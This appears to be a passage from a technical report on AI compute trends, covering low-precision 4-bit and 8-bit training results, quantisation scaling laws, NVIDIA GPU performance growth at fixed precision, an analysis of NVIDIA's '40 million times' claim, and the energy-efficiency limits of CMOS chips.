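N and D are parameters and training tokens, as before, P is the number of bits, and Nₑ is the effective number of parameters. The three brackets cover the weights, the activations and the stored data that attention uses, and each γ measures how sensitive that part is to rounding. The other letters are fitted constants. Kumar and colleagues also fitted an offset in each exponent, which the formula above omits. With their constants and offsets, Nₑ is about 83% of N for an 8-bit model and only about 19% for a 4-bit model.

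Shorter numbers also reduce the compute each operation needs, so a developer can use more parameters or tokens within the same budget. Kumar and colleagues assume that compute is proportional to the number of bits, P, which gives a training compute of (6/16) × N × D × P. Because α and β are equal in their fit, the best precision is the one that yields the most effective parameters per bit. They put this optimum at 7 to 8 bits, whatever the compute budget. Their later tests, which used floating-point numbers instead and models of up to about 1.7 billion parameters, agreed with this estimate.

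In *QuEST*, Panferov, Chen and colleagues (2025) moved the optimum to about 4 bits. They trained models of 30 million to 800 million parameters with both weights and activations in short integer formats. The table compares the two sets of results. Value per bit is the effective share of parameters divided by the number of bits, scaled so that the 16-bit result is 1.

| Bits | Effective share of parameters, Kumar and colleagues | Value per bit | Effective share of parameters, Panferov and colleagues | Value per bit |
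|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 1.7 | 1.02 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 2.8 |
| 3 | Not fitted | – | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| 2 | Not fitted | – | 0.16 | 1.3 |
| 1 | Not fitted | – | 0.02 | 0.3 |

Much of the difference comes from how values are rounded. Kumar and colleagues used one scale for a whole array of activations, so a few outliers could reduce the precision of the rest. Panferov and colleagues first applied a Hadamard transform, then chose the scale that minimised the average error. In the backward pass, they also ignored gradients for values that rounding had moved too far. The 19% for 4-bit models is therefore better read as the result of one simple method than as a property of 4-bit numbers.

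Kumar and colleagues looked for the lowest loss at a given amount of training compute, while Panferov and colleagues looked for the lowest loss at a given model size and amount of inference compute, and assumed that training compute was not a constraint. QuEST runs the whole backward pass, about two thirds of the training arithmetic, in 16 bits. Even if a Rubin chip ran the forward pass 8.75 times as fast (the ratio of its dense 4-bit and 16-bit ratings), training would be only about 1.4 times as fast, so a 4-bit optimum in QuEST mainly benefits inference. Kumar and colleagues also rounded only the forward pass, but their compute formula counts all the arithmetic at the lower precision, which overstates the savings from low-precision formats.

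*Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* (2025), by researchers at Tencent and three universities, treats exponent and mantissa bits separately. The team trained 366 models, most of them with 41 million to 679 million parameters, and fitted an extra term for the loss that rounding adds:

**extra loss ∝ (Dᵝ ÷ Nᵅ) × log₂B ÷ [(E + 0.5)^δ × (M + 0.5)^ν]**

B is the number of values that share a scale, E the number of exponent bits and M the number of mantissa bits. The formula gives E2M1 as the best layout for 4 bits and E4M3 for 8, the layouts that chipmakers already use. According to the formula, the most efficient precision is between 4 and 8 bits for compute budgets from 10²¹ to 10³¹ operations, a range that includes today's largest training runs and far larger ones. Unlike in Kumar and colleagues' law, the optimal precision rises slowly with the budget.

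Because the extra loss grows with D, the formula also implies that training on more data can eventually make a low-precision model worse. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the team calculates that more data starts to hurt at 1,730 trillion tokens in BF16, 27 trillion in FP8 and only 0.4 trillion in FP4. NVIDIA has since trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in 4 bits without reaching such a point, so either model size and better methods raise the limit considerably or the formula is too pessimistic. The formula may be too optimistic in another respect, because the team's main experiments rounded only one of the two inputs to each multiplication, whereas a chip needs both in 4 bits to reach its 4-bit speed.

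### Training runs with trillions of tokens

NVIDIA's 4-bit training run of a 12-billion-parameter model used about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. The team compared it with a run of the same model in FP8, an 8-bit format, so the result doesn't include any degradation from going from 16 bits to 8. The 4-bit model's loss stayed less than 1% above the FP8 model's for the first 8 trillion tokens. The gap then widened to slightly more than 1.5% as NVIDIA reduced the learning rate, the size of each update, towards the end of training.

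Benchmark scores changed less than loss did. The 4-bit model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for the FP8 model. It did slightly better on average in mathematics and worse in coding (56.7% against 59.5%), though NVIDIA suspects the coding difference is noise. Switching to BF16 for the last 18% of training closed the gap in loss. Switching only the forward pass reduced the gap to 0.5% and moved 6% of the total computation to BF16.

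Closing even a small percentage gap in loss can take much more data. NVIDIA also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens in BF16, NVFP4 and MXFP4. Loss was about 1.5% higher than BF16 with NVFP4 and 2.5% higher with MXFP4, and the MXFP4 model needed 36% more tokens to match the NVFP4 one. If closing the remaining 1.5% gap took extra tokens at the same rate, NVFP4 would need more than 1.5 times as many tokens to match BF16. The increase would probably be larger in longer runs, where each additional token lowers the loss by less.

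*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), a white paper on the company's next family of models, reports that the 12-billion-parameter run simulated 4-bit arithmetic by rounding numbers to 4 bits and then multiplying them in BF16. The run could show whether a model learns from such numbers, but not whether training gets faster. NVIDIA used the chips' 4-bit multipliers for the Nemotron 3 family. Tests for the new family also found more layers that were sensitive to 4-bit rounding. The models combine attention with Mamba layers, which carry a fixed-size summary of the text. In the smallest model, up to 40% of the values in the Mamba layers' output weights became zero in NVFP4, so NVIDIA moved those weights to an 8-bit format.

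*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the largest of these runs, which NVIDIA believes is the largest stable and accurate NVFP4 training run so far. The model has 550 billion parameters, activates 55 billion per token and trained on 20 trillion tokens, which comes to about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. NVIDIA kept the last 16 of the model's 108 layers in higher precision, along with the embeddings and several kinds of sensitive weights in the other layers.

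A full second run in BF16 would have been very expensive, so NVIDIA took copies of the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and trained each one for another 74 billion tokens in BF16. The average loss gap was below 0.4% in every case. The gap was larger in smaller models, at under 1% for one with 3 billion active parameters and under 0.6% for one with 8 billion, according to the white paper. Larger models therefore seem to tolerate 4-bit training better.

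Ultra's true gap may be somewhat larger. The BF16 branches started from weights that had trained in 4 bits, and each covered less than 0.4% of the full run. In the branches from 5 and 10 trillion tokens, the gap was still widening, from about 0.27% to 0.33%. In the third it shrank to 0.03%, but both versions were heading towards the same breakdown in training. All three branches also appear to predate the fall in learning rate, which is when the gap grew in NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model.

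Training broke down twice, and neither breakdown was a simple failure of 4-bit multiplication. The first came at about 8 trillion tokens, after NVIDIA tried to save time by accumulating some gradients in BF16 instead of FP32. Part of the model contributed gradients with a weight of only 0.05, and BF16's seven mantissa bits were too few to preserve them. The problem went away when NVIDIA returned to FP32. NVIDIA never found the cause of the second breakdown, at about 16 trillion tokens, and switching everything to BF16 didn't help. The team went back to 15 trillion tokens, began reducing the learning rate early and shortened the planned run to 20 trillion tokens.

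Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, compared 4-bit training methods under equal conditions. They trained a standard 8-billion-parameter model and a mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion active parameters on up to 1 trillion tokens each. Their combined method, Mosaic NVFP4, replaces stochastic rounding with a technique that removes bias while adding less noise, tries two scales for each block, and uses finer scaling instead of NVIDIA's square blocks of weights. The final loss gap to BF16 was less than 1.2% for the 8-billion-parameter model and less than 0.81% for the mixture-of-experts model. These gaps were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points smaller, respectively, than with NVIDIA's 2025 method, and training loss differed by at most 0.06% between repeated runs.

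The better method still needed some high-precision layers. With every layer in 4 bits, the 8-billion-parameter model trained normally for 300 billion tokens and then diverged. Keeping the last 15% of the network in BF16 prevented this. A close variant of the method had worked without high-precision layers on small models over short runs, so success at small scale was a poor guide. Weaker methods also often looked better at first, and the ranking settled only well after 150 billion tokens. This is a reason for caution about all three scaling laws, since Kumar and colleagues, for example, stopped at 26 billion tokens.

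### The speed limit that high-precision layers set

If a share h of the arithmetic stays in BF16 and the rest runs s times as fast, the whole runs faster by a factor of

**speedup = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)**

If 15% of the arithmetic stays in BF16 and the rest runs 8.75 times as fast, as Rubin's dense ratings allow, the time falls to 0.15 + 0.85 ÷ 8.75 = 0.247 of the original. The speedup is about 4, less than half of what the ratings suggest. The 15% left in BF16 would limit the speedup to 6.7 even if the 4-bit arithmetic took no time.

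FP8 training requires keeping less of the model in BF16 than 4-bit training does. NVIDIA's FP8 comparison model kept 3 of its 62 blocks, about 5%, in BF16. The table gives the limits for both approaches relative to training entirely in BF16, based on dense ratings.

| Chip | 4-bit rating ÷ 16-bit rating | 4-bit training, 15% in BF16 | 4-bit training, 15% in FP8 | FP8 training, 5% in BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
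| B200 | 4 | 2.8× | 3.5× | 1.9× |
| B300 | 6 | 3.4× | 4.6× | 1.9× |
| Rubin | 8.75 | 4.0× | 7.6× | 3.7× |

On a B300, 4-bit training with BF16 exceptions could be about 80% faster than FP8 training. On Rubin the advantage shrinks to 8%, because 16-bit arithmetic is so slow relative to 8-bit arithmetic that the BF16 layers take more than half of the time. Rubin's fast 4-bit arithmetic will speed up training much more if developers can keep the sensitive layers in 8 bits. NVIDIA lists this as an option and has done it for the Mamba output weights, but the final layers were in BF16 both in the experiments by Agrusa and colleagues and in the 12-billion-parameter model.

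These limits cover only the matrix multiplications in the layers. Rounding, Hadamard transforms, attention scores and communication between chips also take time, and Ultra kept more than 15% of its network in higher-precision formats. Speed measurements of complete 4-bit training runs are scarce because most of this research concerns accuracy. For inference, Panferov and colleagues compared 4-bit integer with BF16 arithmetic on a consumer graphics card. Single layers of a 7-billion-parameter model ran 2.3 to 3.9 times as fast, but a complete 800-million-parameter model processed its input only 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. Overheads slow small models more, so large models should gain more than the complete model did, though still less than the hardware ratings imply.

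### Whether a 4-bit operation counts as one FLOP

The usual counts of training compute ignore precision and put Ultra at 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The compute formula from Kumar and colleagues instead weights each operation by its number of bits, so a 4-bit operation counts as a quarter of a 16-bit one. If 15% of Ultra's operations were in 16 bits and the rest in 4, its total would be about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 16-bit terms. That is lower by a factor of 2.8, which is also the limit on the speedup for a B200.

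The best way to count operations depends on the purpose. Weighting them by the speed at which the chip performs them makes sense for estimating how many chips a run occupied, or for how long. An unweighted count is more accurate for estimating how much a model learned, though it probably overstates learning slightly. NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter experiment implies that an operation in an NVFP4 run contributed roughly 0.65 times as much as one in a BF16 run, and the 4-bit models in QuEST performed as though they had 70% of their parameters. Finishing a run in higher precision recovers much of this loss, so the correction for a well-run project should be smaller.

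A plain count of operations, which ignores their precision, can inflate forecasts of training compute. A developer who moves from BF16 to NVFP4 can perform perhaps three or four times as many operations with the same number of chips. The model does learn more as a result, but the increase happens only once, and a trend line fitted through it would project the same gain repeatedly.

### How far precision can still fall

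Precision can be halved only twice more from 4 bits, to 2 bits and then to 1. Weights alone may tolerate both halvings. Maskey and colleagues used quantisation-aware training to round weights to a few values chosen to fit each array, leaving activations in 16 bits. Their fitted constants imply that weights stored in nominally 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits keep about 31%, 49%, 62% and 72% of a model's effective parameters, respectively. A 1-bit model loses more than two thirds of its effective size but needs less than a tenth of the memory of a 16-bit model, including its scale factors.

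The test compared three models that each needed about 7.8 gigabytes for their weights: 4 billion parameters at 16 bits, 12 billion at 4 bits and 31 billion at 1 bit. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, they scored 33%, 51% and 52% respectively. The 1-bit model also did best on most other tests, although the 4-bit model did better on school mathematics. All three trained on equivalent data, so the 1-bit model took nearly eight times as much training compute as the 16-bit one. Its advantage is better performance for a given amount of memory. The chip still expands the weights to 16 bits before multiplying, and by a batch size of 256 there was no speedup.

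Faster arithmetic would require activations to use fewer bits too, and lowering their precision does much more harm than lowering that of weights. In QuEST, models with both weights and activations in 2 bits had an effective size of only 16% of their parameter count, and 1-bit models 2%. Going from 4 bits to 2 would at best double the speed, while cutting the effective size by more than three quarters. Unless someone finds a much better method, 4 bits is close to the lowest useful precision for general matrix arithmetic.

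Even a perfect 4-bit method would add little to a ten-year projection. If going from 16 bits to 8 and from 8 to 4 each doubled the rated speed with no loss of quality, the total gain would be a factor of four. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has recently grown 2.5× a year, and at that rate a fourfold gain takes about 18 months.

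## How fast chips improve when precision is held fixed

Rubin's highest rating, for sparse 4-bit arithmetic, is about 2,400 times that of the P100, NVIDIA's leading AI chip of 2016. In dense 16-bit arithmetic, which both chips support, Rubin is about 190 times as fast. The second ratio is a better basis for a projection because it leaves out the gain from shorter numbers, but it still includes a few large one-time gains.

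### NVIDIA's data-centre chips since 2007

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, collected the peak ratings of 102 GPUs that NVIDIA released between 2007 and 2025. They fitted a curve of constant percentage growth to each quantity, then repeated the fit with only the fastest GPU of each year. All speeds in the table are for dense arithmetic.

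| Quantity | Growth per year, all GPUs | Doubling time (years) | Growth per year, fastest GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62.3% | 1.43 | 68.7% |
| 32-bit speed | 51.4% | 1.67 | 57.8% |
| 64-bit speed, chips with many 64-bit units | 40.1% | 2.05 | 41.2% |
| 64-bit speed, chips with few | 20.1% | 3.79 | – |
| Memory size | 23.4% | 3.29 | 29.8% |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 3.41 | 29.6% |
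| Launch price | 14.8% | 5.03 | 22.7% |
| Power | 4.6% | 15 | 8.6% |

At 62% a year, 16-bit speed grows about 127-fold in a decade. The fastest chips improved at nearly the rate of Intel's desktop processors in the late 1990s, the best years of Moore's law. Memory bandwidth grew much more slowly. The P100 could perform about 29 dense 16-bit operations in the time it took to fetch one byte from memory, and Rubin can perform 208. 64-bit speed peaked with the H100 in 2022.

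The 16-bit trend mixes two precisions, because NVIDIA's chips had no 16-bit hardware before the P100 and Del Sozzo and colleagues used 32-bit ratings for the earlier ones. The P100's successor, the V100, introduced tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices in a single instruction. *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a set of slides by NVIDIA's chief scientist (Dally, 2023), lists the P100 at 21.2 teraFLOP/s and the V100 at 125, both for 16-bit arithmetic. Growth since the V100 has been slower, especially after allowing for the second die that NVIDIA added with Blackwell.

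| Period | Gain in dense 16-bit speed | Growth per year | Growth per year, per die |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 to V100 (2016–2017) | 5.9× | 490% | 490% |
| V100 to H100 (2017–2022) | 7.9× | 51% | 51% |
| H100 to Rubin (2022–2026) | 4.0× | 42% | 19% |

The 19% in the last row partly reflects what chip designers chose to build. Dense 8-bit speed per die rose by about 45% a year between the H100 and Rubin. Del Sozzo and colleagues left 8-bit and 4-bit speeds out of their study because they expected those speeds to follow the 16-bit trend. Rubin's 8-bit rating doesn't follow it, so forecasters now need a separate trend for each format.

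Epoch AI finds that 16-bit performance has grown by only 36% a year, which compounds to about 22-fold in a decade. This trend covers chips from several manufacturers and excludes the gain from tensor cores, which Epoch AI treats as a separate improvement. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that a trend without tensor cores misses much of the progress. They are right about the past, since AI developers do use tensor cores. But designers can introduce tensor cores only once, so the 36% rate looks like the safer starting point for the next ten years. Growth per die from the V100 to Rubin also averages 36% a year.

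NVIDIA's chips are still a fair guide to the whole market. The speed of AMD's chips has grown faster recently, but much of that growth was catching up. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, AMD's best GPU had a fifth of the 16-bit speed of NVIDIA's best in 2017, and by 2025 AMD's best was 12% faster.

### The claim of 40 million times more compute

At its developer conference in March 2026, NVIDIA (2026) showed a video that credited its new platform with "40 million times more compute in just ten years". The technology site Wccftech repeated the figure in the headline of an article by Mujtaba, *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years*. Neither the keynote nor the article explains how NVIDIA calculated the figure.

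The video opens with the DGX-1, an April 2016 computer with eight P100s and a speed of 170 teraFLOP/s. TechSpot labels that speed as peak 16-bit performance, and Dally's figure of 21.2 teraFLOP/s per chip gives the same total. The video ends with a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, rated at 3.6 exaFLOP/s in sparse 4-bit arithmetic. The ratio of the two speeds is about 21,000, and 40 million is nearly 1,900 times larger than that.

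| System in 2026 | Rating | Multiple of the DGX-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rack of 72 Rubin GPUs | 288 petaFLOP/s (16-bit, dense) | 1,700 |
| Same rack | 3.6 exaFLOP/s (4-bit, sparse) | 21,000 |
| 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs | 2 zettaFLOP/s (4-bit, sparse) | 12 million |
| System needed to reach 40 million | 6.8 zettaFLOP/s | 40 million |

NVIDIA also sells a group of 40 racks, including racks of processors and storage, as a single unit. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives its rating as 60 exaFLOP/s, which is only about 350,000 times the DGX-1's. Reaching 40 million times would take some 136,000 Rubin GPUs at their sparse 4-bit rating, which would need a site of about 340 megawatts. The most likely explanation is that NVIDIA compared one computer in 2016 with a large data centre in 2026, although it may also have included gains from software.

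Even the ratio of 21,000 owes little to faster 16-bit arithmetic on each piece of silicon. It breaks down as follows.

| Source of the gain from DGX-1 to Rubin rack | Factor |
|---|---|
| More GPUs in the system (8 to 72) | 9 |
| Two dies per GPU instead of one | 2 |
| Step from P100 to V100, mainly tensor cores | 5.9 |
| Other gains in dense 16-bit speed per die, V100 to Rubin | 16 |
| Shorter numbers (16 bits to 4) | 8.75 |
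| Counting operations that the chip skips | 1.43 |

Buying more hardware accounts for a factor of 18. The 16-fold gain per die came over the nine years since the V100, and it is the only factor in the table that measures continuing improvement at fixed precision.

### Where a thousandfold gain came from

Dally's slides from 2023 analyse the claim that a single NVIDIA chip's inference speed rose a thousandfold in ten years. Merritt's post on NVIDIA's blog, *Heeding Huang's Law*, calls this gain Huang's law, after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The series starts at 3.94 teraFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic and ends with the H100's 4,000 teraFLOP/s in sparse 8-bit arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise Huang's law for mixing precisions in this way and say that the resulting estimate of progress is nearly double their own.

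In a Singapore talk published in June 2026, Dally (2026, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*) extended the comparison to Blackwell and reported a 5,000-fold gain over 12 years. The transcript has no figure for complex instructions over this longer period, but dividing the total gain by the other factors leaves about 13.

| Source of gain | Kepler (2012) to H100 | Kepler (2012) to Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
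| Shorter number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | About 13× |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Second die | – | 2× |
| Total | 1,000× | 5,000× |

Complex instructions save energy by doing more arithmetic for each instruction the chip has to fetch and decode. With figures scaled to an older manufacturing process, Dally puts the energy needed to fetch and decode one instruction and fetch its inputs at 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). A single multiply-and-add takes 1.5 picojoules, so this overhead is 20 times the energy of the arithmetic. A tensor-core instruction does 128 operations, using 110 picojoules for the arithmetic and the same 30 for overhead. In current GPUs the overhead has fallen to about 11%, so eliminating it would raise efficiency by little more than a tenth.

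Dally's factor of 32 for number formats is also based on energy. Dally reasons that halving the bits cuts the energy of a multiplication to about a quarter, whereas rated speed has usually only doubled with each halving. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, so rated speed would account for a factor of 8. The remaining factor of 4 would then count as improvement in the chip at fixed precision. Both ways of dividing the credit are valid, but a forecaster who combines Dally's 32 with the trend in 16-bit speed would count some of the progress twice.

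Manufacturing is the factor most certain to recur, but its contribution is small. Dally credits it with a threefold gain in performance per watt over the period, as processes went from 28 nanometres to 4. The figures in the process names fell sevenfold, but he explains that the names are "a little bit made up" and that the spacing of the metal wires shrank by slightly less than a factor of three. A threefold gain in 12 years is 9.6% a year, or 2.5-fold in a decade.

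Designers can also keep adding dies, but each one increases cost and power use. Greater sparsity is possible in principle. Dally's 2023 list of future directions includes keeping fewer than two of every four values, though models would have to tolerate the loss.

Dally is more optimistic about number formats than the training experiments justify. He said in Singapore that "you can go quite a bit less than four bits" and hinted at methods in forthcoming GPUs. That may be true for stored weights, but so far it has worked badly for activations. When an audience member doubted that compute could grow another 10 million times in ten years, Dally conceded that designers had already used up some of the easy gains, but said NVIDIA could still achieve that growth by doubling performance with every GPU generation.

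The gain over a decade depends on the length of a generation. A gain of 5,000 times in 12 years is about one doubling a year. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026) says that NVIDIA plans a new architecture every couple of years and updates the product family each year. Doubling with each new architecture would give a factor of 32 in a decade, while doubling every year would give about 1,000. In either case, the remaining growth towards 10 million would have to come from using more chips.

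### Performance per dollar

Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It divides the combined speed of all the chips sold in a quarter by the total spent on them, in 2025 dollars, so widely sold chips count for more. To compare number formats, it multiplies each chip's rated operations per second by the number of bits per operation. The result rose from about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar in early 2023 to 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025.

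Performance per dollar rose at only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, while most buyers were still choosing the H100, then roughly doubled in a year as spending moved to Blackwell. Twelve quarters with one large change of chip generation are weak evidence for a ten-year growth rate. Over ten years, the rate from the first six quarters would give less than a doubling, while the rate from the last six would give about a thousandfold increase.

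Multiplying by bits only partly removes the effect of precision. An H100 scores the same in 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, but Rubin scores 2.2 times as high in 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. As Rubin comes to make up most sales, Epoch AI's measure could therefore rise faster than 16-bit performance per dollar.

According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at launch and has roughly 200 times the performance in bit-operations. That makes it 37 times as cost-effective, a gain of 49% a year over nine years. Dense 16-bit speed rose only about 118-fold, which is a 21-fold gain per dollar, or 41% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues also find 41% a year for dense 16-bit speed per dollar across NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, although they use launch prices without adjusting for inflation.

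For a projection at fixed 16-bit precision, 41% a year is a better choice than 49%. Over ten years, it compounds to a factor of 31 instead of 54. Both rates include the introduction of tensor cores, so even 31 may be too high.

Much of the price is also profit, which could change without better engineering. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e gives 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar, while NVIDIA's GB300 gives 2.3 times. But Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, and NVIDIA's at what customers pay, which includes NVIDIA's margin. Some of Google's advantage would disappear if it sold its chips at a similar margin. Competition that forced NVIDIA to cut its prices would raise performance per dollar, but only until the margin was gone.

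### Performance per watt

FLOP/s per watt and FLOP per joule are the same number, since one watt is one joule per second. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) estimates that the energy efficiency of leading chips doubles about every two years, and as of late 2026 Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gives a rate of roughly 40% a year. Epoch AI's earlier *Trends in machine learning hardware* found slower growth in 32-bit efficiency, with a doubling every three years for AI chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues find growth of 55% a year for dense 16-bit arithmetic on the fastest GPUs, but they use 32-bit ratings for the oldest chips.

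Comparisons of efficiency also depend on whose power they include. The table uses dense ratings and gives trillions of FLOP per joule.

| Hardware | Power included | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Chip and its memory, 700 watts | 1.4 | 2.8 | – |
| Server with eight H100s | Whole server, 11.3 kilowatts | 0.7 | 1.4 | – |
| Site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs | Whole site, 100 megawatts | 1.6 | 7 | 14 |

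From the H100 server to the Rubin site, efficiency rose 2.3-fold in four years in 16-bit arithmetic and fivefold in 8-bit, or 23% and 50% a year. The server is a fairer baseline than the H100 chip alone, although its figure omits the cooling of the building. Comparing the chip's 1.4 with the site's 1.6 would suggest almost no progress in 16-bit efficiency. Both gains would be smaller without the power management that NVIDIA assumes for the site.

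### Switching, wires and the limits of silicon

Physics limits how long efficiency can keep growing. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least k_B × T × ln 2 of heat, where k_B is the Boltzmann constant and T is the temperature. At 27 °C this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which allows about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. The Rubin site performs 1.4 × 10¹³ dense 4-bit operations per joule, about 25 million times fewer. That ratio isn't a direct measure of the room left for improvement because, as *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) points out, one floating-point operation involves many bit operations.

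Reliability raises the limit further, because thermal noise would cause constant errors in a transistor switching at the Landauer energy. According to *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026), logic that must always give the right answer needs about 100 × k_B × T per switch, or 0.4 attojoules (0.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules). Neural networks tolerate some errors, so they could in principle use less.

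Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient a chip could become with CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all processors. They chose 4-bit arithmetic because it needs the least energy of the formats that AI can plausibly use. Their estimate for switching multiplies two quantities:

**energy per operation = energy per switch × number of switches**

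They assumed that each switch uses between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules. A simple 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, and typically about a tenth of a circuit's transistors switch in each cycle, so they took 30 switches per operation as the minimum. They set the maximum at 3,000 because real chips also need circuits to control the arithmetic. Together, these ranges give between 3.3 × 10¹⁴ and 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule, with a geometric mean of 1.9 × 10¹⁶.

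Wires lower the estimate. Sending a bit along a wire means charging it, and the energy depends on the wire's capacitance and the square of the voltage:

**energy = ½ × capacitance × voltage²**

The capacitance of a centimetre of wire has hardly changed as transistors have shrunk, and Ho and colleagues doubt that better insulating materials could cut it by more than a factor of four. At their figure of 2 picofarads per centimetre and a supply of 0.65 volts, charging one millimetre of wire takes about 42 femtojoules (42 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules). The whole Rubin site uses only 71 femtojoules per dense 4-bit operation at its rated speed. A chip can therefore reach such efficiency only by reusing each number many times near where it is stored. Fetching data from separate memory chips takes far more energy, about 5 picojoules per bit in Ho and colleagues' table of typical values.

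The third source of loss in the model is leakage, the current that flows even when transistors are idle. Including all three sources gives a central estimate of the limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of processors in 2023.

This estimate is very uncertain. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses it to cap the world's computing and puts the values two standard deviations below and above it at 1.6 × 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷. The table compares them with the Rubin site's dense 4-bit efficiency and shows how long growth of 40% a year could continue.

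| Estimate of the CMOS limit | 4-bit FLOP per joule | Multiple of the Rubin site | Years at 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 11 | 7 |
| Central | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 340 | 17 |
| High | 10¹⁷ | 7,000 | 26 |

Ten more years of improvement at 40% a year would be a 29-fold gain. The central estimate allows for that, but the low one doesn't. The multiples are larger than they would be for the chip alone, because the site's power includes cooling, networks and other processors. They also apply only to 4-bit arithmetic. A 16-bit multiplication needs roughly 16 times as many transistors, so a developer who needs 16-bit precision would face a much lower limit.

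Ho and colleagues exclude reversible computing, to which their limit would not apply. Reversible computing would recover some of the energy in each switch instead of losing it all as heat, but it would require a substantial redesign of today's circuits.

Later papers are less optimistic about CMOS. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the floor at about 100 femtojoules per operation, citing Ho and colleagues among others, and argues that further progress will need new devices and materials. But Ho and colleagues' central estimate works out at 0.2 femtojoules for a 4-bit operation, and the Rubin site already uses only 71. A floor of 100 femtojoules can't be a general limit, though it may make sense for longer formats, for which the Rubin site uses about 140 femtojoules (8-bit) and 625 (16-bit).

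An experimental NVIDIA chip suggests how much efficiency engineers can still gain with existing transistors. Dally's 2023 slides report that the chip, made on a 5-nanometre process, performs 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, nearly seven times the Rubin site's figure. The comparison favours the chip because half of the input values in the test were zero, and the chip, at only 0.153 square millimetres, has none of the networks or cooling of a full site.

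It also ran at 0.46 volts, the bottom of its range. Energy falls with the square of the voltage, so running at 0.46 volts instead of the maximum of 1.05 cuts the energy of each switch about fivefold. But transistors switch more slowly at low voltage, and the chip's clock ranges from 1,760 megahertz down to 152. Operators could save energy the same way by running chips more slowly, but they would have to buy far more of them for the same total speed.

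### Announced chips and changing specifications

NVIDIA's public plans cover only the next two years. Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, will have four dies per package instead of Rubin's two. The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* lists it at 100 petaFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic, with 1 terabyte of memory and 32 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. That speed is exactly double Rubin's sparse rating, so speed per die does not improve. A trend line based on packages would still show a doubling in one year.

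Feynman, due in 2028, will stack dies and use custom memory. NVIDIA has not said how fast it will be. The Next Platform expects at least eight GPU dies in each package, partly because newer manufacturing equipment will halve the maximum size of a die. If that is right, some of the increase from four dies to eight would only make up for smaller dies.

Plans this close to production still change. In September 2025 NVIDIA announced Rubin CPX, a chip for processing very long inputs. By March 2026 the chip was no longer on the roadmap, and NVIDIA was promoting a different kind of inference chip, from the start-up Groq. Lockwood (2026), in *GTC 2026 recap*, concludes that NVIDIA dropped Rubin CPX within about three months of announcing it, though The Next Platform thinks it may be too early to rule the chip out.

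Accounts of the Rubin Ultra rack also differ. In 2025 NVIDIA promised 15 exaFLOP/s, according to R&D World, which is consistent with 144 packages at 100 petaFLOP/s each. Tom's Hardware reports that the 2026 version still holds 144 packages, but Lockwood thought the rack on display looked half as dense as the one shown a year earlier. The two versions are hard to compare because NVIDIA switched from counting dies to counting packages.

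NVIDIA has revised Rubin's specifications both up and down. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU*, an article on the 2025 plans, gives its memory bandwidth as 13 terabytes per second. By March 2026 it was 22, according to the specifications Mujtaba published. NVIDIA now lists 19.2, 13% below the March figure, and has cut the speed of the links between GPUs by 17%, from 3.6 terabytes per second to 3. The dense 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit ratings stayed the same throughout 2026, so a forecast that tracked only FLOP/s would have missed both cuts.

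## How much rated speed becomes useful work in training and inference

A chip reaches its rated speed only if every multiplier works in every cycle. Large training runs usually achieve between a third and two fifths of that speed in 16-bit arithmetic. In inference, the share ranges from well under 1%, when a server answers one user as fast as it can, to about a third, when it serves hundreds of users at once.

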